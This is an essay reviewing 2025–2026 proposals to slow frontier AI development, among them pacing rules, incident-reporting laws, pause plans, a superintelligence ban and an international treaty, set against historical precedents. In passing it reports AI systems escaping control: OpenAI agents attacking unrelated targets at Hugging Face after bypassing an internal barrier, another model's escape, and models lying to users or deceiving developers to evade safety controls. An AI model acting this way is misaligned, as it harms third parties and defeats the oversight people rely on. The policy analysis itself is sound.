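In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher, to launch a nonprofit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. A bottleneck is anything outside a model that limits its effects. For example, AI might find new drugs quickly, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes their plan to measure particular benefits and harms, and to study how to make institutions more resilient. They grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they object to making preservation of the status quo a goal in itself.

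Recursive self-improvement could undermine this case. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still doubts that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. The new laboratory will also test whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly as an early warning.

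In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. They think the resulting models would be so capable that claims about what AI can't do would be irrelevant. The two sides disagree largely about whether clinical trials, laws, supply chains and other outside limits would still hold back such a system. If these limits would, people will have time to find and repair harms as they appear, but otherwise they may no longer be able to act on the evidence by the time they have it.

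### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change within months, but evidence about their effects takes longer to collect, and major laws often take years to pass. A government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules and then struggle to remove them, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm in the meantime.

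The 2026 review shows how quickly an assessment can age. It came out in February and covers evidence published before December 2025. The review judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. The Hugging Face incident followed in July. It fell well short of that scenario, but a government relying on the review would have wanted to know about it.

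Governments can ease the dilemma by slowing AI's progress so that evidence has time to catch up, or by trying to produce evidence faster. Supporters of evidence-based AI policy, including Bommasani and Narayanan, concentrate on producing it faster. They want governments to reward testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety work, and monitor harms after release. They would also protect independent researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards and so risk losing access or being sued.

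They ask researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. They also suggest deciding in advance which findings should trigger which response. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Such an agreement would also help against the objection that research can be used to delay action, because governments could use the agreement to trigger a pause as easily as a new safety test.

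*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers worldwide agree, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, now supports both study and a slowdown. In 2023 he thought a pause was unrealistic because China would carry on if the United States stopped, and he didn't sign the Future of Life Institute's letter. He wanted far more effort put into learning how to control AI. But in October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional ban. He was also a senior adviser on the 2026 review. People who cite his earlier remarks as a case for study instead of slowing leave out his later support for the ban.

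### Laws on reporting incidents

Companies learn about many AI failures first and may prefer to keep them quiet, so studying AI's harms while it stays in use works better if companies have to report failures. California now requires such reports under SB 53. The state's legislators wrote that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor AI's effects after deployment (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

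All developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). So the exemption Amodei cited for companies with revenue under $500 million does not cover this duty. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a public safety authority within 24 hours. Cal OES runs a website where developers and the public can file reports confidentially.

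The duty covers only a few kinds of event. The National Law Review lists unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly worse medical advice would probably never appear in these reports.

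SB 53 also seems not to have covered the best-known incident of 2026, the OpenAI hack. The law applies to certain incidents outside an evaluation, and this one began during testing. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local reported that the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators whose access OpenAI had limited. KQED reported that, a day before announcing the hack, OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape by another unreleased model.

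Independent researchers can't yet learn much from the reports companies do file. California won't start publishing anonymised annual summaries until January 2027, and the reports themselves are exempt from its public records law. Officials may spot a pattern in the reports, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether they have.

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for models and for systems that people use in sensitive areas. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's analysis of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though that analysis predates recent changes to the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those changes put the AI Office in charge of systems that a company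 builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive reports of serious incidents.

Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have longer to comply. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 to postpone their obligations until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of products already under EU safety law. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the postponed parts as sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems is in another chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that define "high-risk". So a company whose hiring software discriminates against women probably won't have to report the discrimination under that duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

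## The case that slowing is possible and needed

Studying AI's harms helps only if people have time to act on what they learn. Many people who want to slow AI fear that time is running short, and four proposals made since November 2025 are meant to provide more of it. The mildest would make companies wait a few months before using a new model to build its successor. The strictest would forbid large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades.

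### Amodei's pacing plan

Amodei had two reasons for proposing his plan in September 2026. The first was that AI was speeding up its own development, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. METR provided some evidence of the speed-up in November, when it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is only his judgement, but if he is right, the danger could begin in March 2027, which leaves little time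 to pass a law.

The plan had three steps, which need not happen in order. Each frontier company would let embedded evaluators examine its training process and finished models to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered them. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

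In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them roughly as follows:

1. Companies assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
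3. Embedded evaluators check that each company's safety practices work as it describes them.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach set levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh thinks the powers to block training come close to requiring a licence to train. In September Amodei also considered capping the compute companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

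An agency could substantially lengthen the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed. If each model helps build a better one, a 60-day wait limits this cycle to at most six rounds a year, however fast the models work. A 90-day wait limits it to four, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted limits it to 26. Companies can keep using older models during a wait, so each wait delays progress by less than its full length.

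*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how such a rule might work. The developer starts the waiting period by sending an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the period ends, staff may use that version only for safety testing, though they may keep training it. The auditor can allow early use in an emergency. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's version, which lets staff use a new model for any safety or security work, but it may be easier to check because nobody has to decide whether a particular piece of research will make future models safer or more capable.

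Lifland has estimated how much time these measures would gain. If a 60- to 90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about 2 months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model would gain only two or three days, since its other research continues. These estimates are very uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, the wait alone would provide only a small part of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and the thresholds would have to provide most of it.

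The November essay also covers liability, which the first one left out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. This standard is weaker than strict liability, which would make them pay even if they had been careful. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stronger laws than Congress does. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

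### Agreed limits and the employees' statement

Hours after Amodei published his principles, Altman and Brockman made a looser proposal. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) reports that they want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman also said the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grew.

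In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also argue for limits. One of their reasons is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Amodei mainly wants time to make models safe, whereas this argument would justify some limit on models that were already safe.

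Their mechanism is much weaker than his. Parekh notes that they give the government no role and propose no waiting period or enforcement. Their limits also restrict how capable AI becomes but not how quickly, so companies could race to each limit and stop only if their safeguards weren't ready. Downes, who writes about online learning, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That criticism would be unfair if companies agreed on a demanding standard of proof, but they haven't set the first limit yet.

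Some of the people who would have to slow AI progress also want slowing to be possible. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures when it appeared in July and soon reached 1,171, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Pachocki and Kaplan signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

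The signatories are a small fraction of the staff at companies as large as Google and Meta, and they didn't endorse any particular plan. But they include senior researchers who know how frontier models are built and would lose some of their work to a slowdown, so their support is better evidence than support from people with nothing at stake.

### Pausing first and then negotiating

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's thresholds would make companies slow down too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans that let companies continue until they can no longer argue convincingly that a model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling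 case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue.

This is a good objection to relying on thresholds alone. It does less damage to Amodei's plan as a whole, because his waiting period would slow companies before they reached a threshold and the government could stop training as well as deployment. But Westover also argues that a company that gives something up by slowing now offers rivals better evidence of its intentions than one that promises to stop later, and Amodei's plan provides less of that evidence.

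Lifland would therefore pause first and negotiate with China afterwards. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the United States could start. At first, companies might have to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for improving models. The government could later allow some training in one of two ways. It could require companies to use, for example, 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Or it could let them use a model to help with AI research only if that model finished training at least nine months earlier.

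Eventually they would like outside assessors to enforce a limit on risk, such as requiring companies to incur less than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. At a constant 1 per cent per month, the chance of catastrophe over a year would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. Few people would accept that from any other industry, so a real limit should be far lower. The authors say their proposals are tentative and took less than a week's work, but they think the government could require companies to slow down today with almost no further preparation.

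How the pause ends depends on China. If China agrees to a deal, the two countries slow down together until developers know with high confidence how to build dangerously capable AI safely. If talks fail, the United States resumes development slowly and tries to slow China too, which Westover says would include sabotage. China may find it harder to trust an offer to negotiate from people who have published a plan to sabotage it.

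### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

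Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology, society shouldn't let them make it more advanced. When he announced the bill, he cited the Hugging Face incident and said that people around the world, rather than "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", should decide humanity's future (Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). His argument is therefore partly about democracy, and part of it would still apply even if the companies learned how to make superintelligence safe.

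Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Fortune quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, as saying that on the current path an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome". People who work on AI disagree widely about this, so his support shows that some insiders want a ban but is only weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

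The definition of superintelligence needs work. AI already exceeds human ability in some areas, such as chess, and a court would need to know how many such abilities make a system superintelligent. The other half of the definition requires someone to judge whether a model could disempower humanity without letting it try.

Requiring approval before deployment would not have stopped the Hugging Face incident, because it happened during testing. After the pause ended, only rules that covered development could prevent a similar incident. Preventing one would therefore depend largely on what rules the new department wrote and who ran it.

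### A treaty that could last decades

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The treaty would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades.

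The treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform). Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the treaty would allow.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training that uses low-precision arithmetic. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could still reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations, but it would take 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

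Limits on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. So the treaty would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI, but the authors admit that a ban on new frontier models would deprive them of benefits those models might have brought, including in medicine.

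Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that societies take strict precautions against much smaller dangers, as in the nuclear industry. They don't think developers are on track to solve alignment in time. Training produces billions of numbers that no one can read as a set of goals, and developers still can't stop current models from lying to users or finding unintended ways to succeed at tasks. These failures are real, but they don't establish a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues base that figure on surveys and expert opinion, which may be badly wrong in either direction.

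They concede that governments lack the political will to sign the treaty, and they describe a way to introduce it in stages. They believed the treaty would have been sufficient in November 2025. But as training methods improve, developers can build more capable models within the same limits, so governments that adopted the treaty now might have to set the limits lower.

### How long, and how many countries

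The four plans would last different lengths of time, mainly because their authors disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks that with the right choices, companies can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. MIRI thinks nobody knows how to do it. Sanders and Casar set no condition that safety researchers could meet, so Congress would have to repeal their ban to end it.

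How long a slowdown needs to be also affects whether one country can do it alone. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown at home would probably be enough, though Amodei's plan includes talks with China. But according to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The United States would probably lose its lead if it slowed by a year or two and China didn't. So even Amodei's relatively modest plan seems to need either Chinese cooperation or some way to hold China back, which helps explain why he wants tighter export controls on chips. Those controls might widen the lead, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate.

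MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If China paused too, MIRI thinks developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It therefore wants every country to join the pause.

Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful about starting with a slowdown in the United States, because it would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. The American lead could then last longer than six months, but no one has tested how quickly Chinese developers would advance without new American models to learn from. The lead still wouldn't last the many years that Lifland thinks alignment needs.

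The plans differ less than their lengths suggest. Lifland names MIRI's treaty as one of the deals the United States could seek during the pause he proposes. Sanders wants the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. A government could begin with Amodei's waiting period and extend it while negotiating. The remaining choice is whether to stop building before the talks begin or continue during them.

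### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Critics of a pause have warned since 2023 that it might never end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause could become permanent too if governments demanded proof of safety before lifting it, because a model might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. A long pause could also create an overhang, a stockpile of chips that might make AI improve very suddenly when training resumed. That prospect would give governments a reason to keep extending the pause.

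The critics also fear what it would take to enforce a long pause. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed to train a dangerous model every year, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years. After ten years the cost will have halved 14 times, so a training run that once cost $100 million will cost about $6,000. Inspectors who began by watching a few companies would eventually have to watch millions of people. Any country that refused to take part might grow enormously rich. On this view, a pause lasting decades would probably need something like a global police state, and people might not get their freedom back when the pause ended.

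Amodei's waiting period largely avoids this problem because it ends automatically for each model. Under his thresholds, however, the agency would have to keep blocking models if no company could show that its next one was safe. Westover accepts that pacing of this kind could last too long, delay AI's benefits and let an adversary build powerful AI first. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, which would help companies challenge a bad decision but wouldn't settle how much proof the agency should demand.

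The United States would end Lifland's initial pause if China refused to cooperate. If the talks succeeded, the longer slowdown would follow. The Sanders-Casar pause should end when the new department sets its rules, but officials who disliked AI could take years to write them. Congress could prevent this by setting a date on which the pause would lapse unless legislators voted to renew it. The ban on superintelligence is meant to be permanent, so its supporters do not see the lack of an end date as a problem.

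The objection is most serious for MIRI's treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is smaller than on the world's current path. They would leave power with a council of the United States, China and perhaps other states instead of a world government. Inspectors would mostly watch chips, which are expensive, come from a few suppliers, and are needed by the thousands for frontier training.

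The treaty also addresses the argument from falling costs by restricting research into better training methods, which could make dangerous models cheap enough for millions of people to build. This would require policing what scientists study and publish. The authors propose to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, and they expect that the restrictions might have to expand. A government could use such powers against researchers it disliked for other reasons. Without the research restrictions, though, the limits on chips would gradually stop working, so a treaty that lasted decades would need either intrusive rules about research or ever wider searches for computers.

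In 2023, critics could also argue that little evidence from real AI systems justified such measures. The Hugging Face incident has weakened that argument, though it justifies some restrictions more easily than decades of them. A treaty as intrusive as MIRI's would be worth its dangers only if the risk of catastrophe were high and milder plans left much of that risk in place.

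## Have calls to slow a technology ever been heeded?

Each of these plans needs a government, or a group of competing companies, to go more slowly than it could. Scientists and governments have slowed promising research because someone asked them to, though usually on a small scale and for a few years at most. Some sceptics therefore go too far when they treat it as a law of history that nobody slows a valuable technology. But since 2023, companies and governments have mostly answered calls to slow AI by promising more testing and oversight instead.

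### Grace's list of slowed technologies

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) disputes the idea that slowing a technology would be radical. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, wrote it three months before the Future of Life Institute's letter. In her experience, even people who feared that AI would kill everyone rarely considered slowing it. She lists about ten areas where she guesses that worries about safety or ethics have held back something of great economic value, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and genetically modified food.

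Grace's best examples come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration, she writes, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone clones human beings or edits their genes, even though doing so might make a country more competitive, and as far as Grace knows, countries never explicitly coordinated this restraint. A scientist in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies went to prison, which counts against the assumption that China will never hold back a useful technology.

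Grace also thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat every force as unlimited, and so dismiss any delay that can't last forever.

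Her list is uneven, and she presents it as guesswork. Fracking is a poor example, since American companies fracked so much that the United States became the world's largest oil producer. Human cloning was cheap to give up because few people would have paid for it. The strep A ban may have cost a great many lives, in which case it is evidence that regulators can delay something valuable but hardly that they do so wisely. (Grace herself has no strong view on which efforts to slow AI are worthwhile. She thinks the first guess should be "probably" and that people should think harder before ruling them out.)

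Still, the list refutes the claim that people never slow a valuable technology. A sceptic can reasonably ask for an example closer to AI, one in which researchers were eager to continue but stopped because someone asked them to.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1974, biologists heeded a call to slow work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They had recently learned to make it and put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

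In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Other research in the field could continue, although they urged caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria. The request was not legally binding, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories in the United States and abroad followed it.

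The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on how to restart. They ranked experiments by estimated danger and matched each rank to a level of containment. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. It began to relax them a few years later, after experiments gave no sign of the dangers people had feared. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to think it had been a mistake.

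Whether or not Watson was right, the episode is evidence against the fear that a temporary pause will become permanent. The pause probably ended partly because the scientists who wanted to resume work also wrote the conditions for doing so.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

The gain-of-function research that alarms people makes viruses deadlier or better at spreading, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011, news emerged that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this work voluntarily for 60 days, and they kept the pause going for about a year. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

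On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. About 20 projects halted at first, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing each risky proposal before paying for it.

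The government could enforce the pause fairly easily by withholding funds, but private and foreign laboratories that took no federal money were free to carry on. The definition of the research covered also caused trouble. NIH decided that a project it was funding on bat coronaviruses, partly carried out in Wuhan, fell outside the pause, and people have argued about that decision ever since. Anyone drafting a pause on "frontier" training runs should expect similar arguments about which runs count.

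In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, though he is unwilling to slow AI.

### Why restraint came more easily to biologists

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, and only a few companies can build frontier models today. The small number of biologists is often given as the reason they could stop, but it only partly distinguishes their case from AI. The main difference is that a laboratory that kept working during the moratorium would have gained some publications, whereas an AI developer that kept working during a pause could take customers from the companies that had stopped.

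Who pays for the research matters more. NIH had leverage over most American biologists because it paid for their work, and a government that funds research can slow it without passing a law. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so to slow it a government has to legislate, use some existing power or get the companies to agree.

There was also little profit to lose in 1974, though scientists could see some coming. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, during the moratorium, and eventually earned about $255 million from it. But Genentech, the first big company in the field, wasn't founded until 1976, and human insulin from modified bacteria reached the market only in 1982. Restraint became harder as the rewards got closer. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified, then destroyed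 the results. AI companies are much further along commercially. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Both pauses were also short or narrow. Berg and his colleagues asked for a delay of unknown length, but the Asilomar conference came seven months later, and a biologist who gave up one experiment could do plenty of others in the meantime. The federal funding pause lasted just over three years and covered a tiny part of virology. These cases are decent precedents for a 60-to-90-day waiting period or a halt to one kind of risky training, but very weak ones for a treaty that might last decades and cover a whole industry.

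Another difference between the 1974 and 2023 letters has since shrunk. The signatories in 1974 included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, so the people asking for a halt would have to stop their own work. Most of the organisers of the 2023 letter were not in that position, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now are.

### The six months after March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If the laboratories couldn't arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

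More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. The best known were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the first days, pranksters also added fake signatures, including one for Yann LeCun, who opposed the pause. None of the leading AI companies agreed to the pause.

None of these companies announced a pause either. In April, Sam Altman said that the letter lacked technical nuance, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time". In May, Google told developers that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, but neither model was stronger than GPT-4, so neither clearly broke the proposed limit. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it publicly that summer.

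By late September 2023, when the six months ended, nobody had released a model clearly more powerful than GPT-4. This is weak evidence that the companies complied, since such models probably took longer than six months to build.

The letter failed to bring about a pause, but its indirect effects are harder to judge. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In October President Biden issued an order requiring developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In November Britain hosted a summit where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

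The letter probably helped bring some of this about by making the subject respectable for politicians. But ChatGPT had appeared only four months earlier, and officials would have taken an interest in AI anyway. People had asked companies to stop, and politicians responded with testing, reporting and more meetings, none of which slowed anyone down.

### The White House accord

Similarly, in 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development, and within three weeks the White House had produced an agreement on how companies should check their own work.

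Trump and the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

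1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
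4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

None of the four limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord does at least apply to training, but it lets the company decide whether to pause. A strict board committee might hold up a training run until staff had fixed a problem, but a lenient one could let it continue.

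The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Some of it may change little. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that OpenAI's model had bypassed an internal barrier of this kind before it attacked Hugging Face.

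The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same phrase to reporters. David Sacks, by contrast, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. According to the text, it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could become a place to negotiate a slower pace or, equally, a reason to tell Congress that the industry is handling the matter.

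The accord did not satisfy people who wanted a slowdown. The newsletter issue *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also introduced Team Human, a new public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, the company that has argued hardest for pacing AI development, has found it hard to turn the idea into law. The draft federal bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, contained no rule on pace. It included a power to block dangerous models, and critics focused on how narrow that power was.

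Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the conditions. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If evaluators found that a model could probably disable a power grid, but only after eight more months of work by a criminal group, a judge might well decide that the danger wasn't imminent. The Hugging Face incident, which did little economic damage, would probably not have met the standard by itself either.

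Even if all the conditions were met, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before acting, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that nothing required the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.

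Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Trahan. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI such as California's SB 53. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would make it harder to block a model than under current law.

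Hashim prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act in how it handles companies' security and the dangers of automated AI research. Anthropic had some reason to want a judge between itself and the government, which had forced it to withdraw two models in June. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

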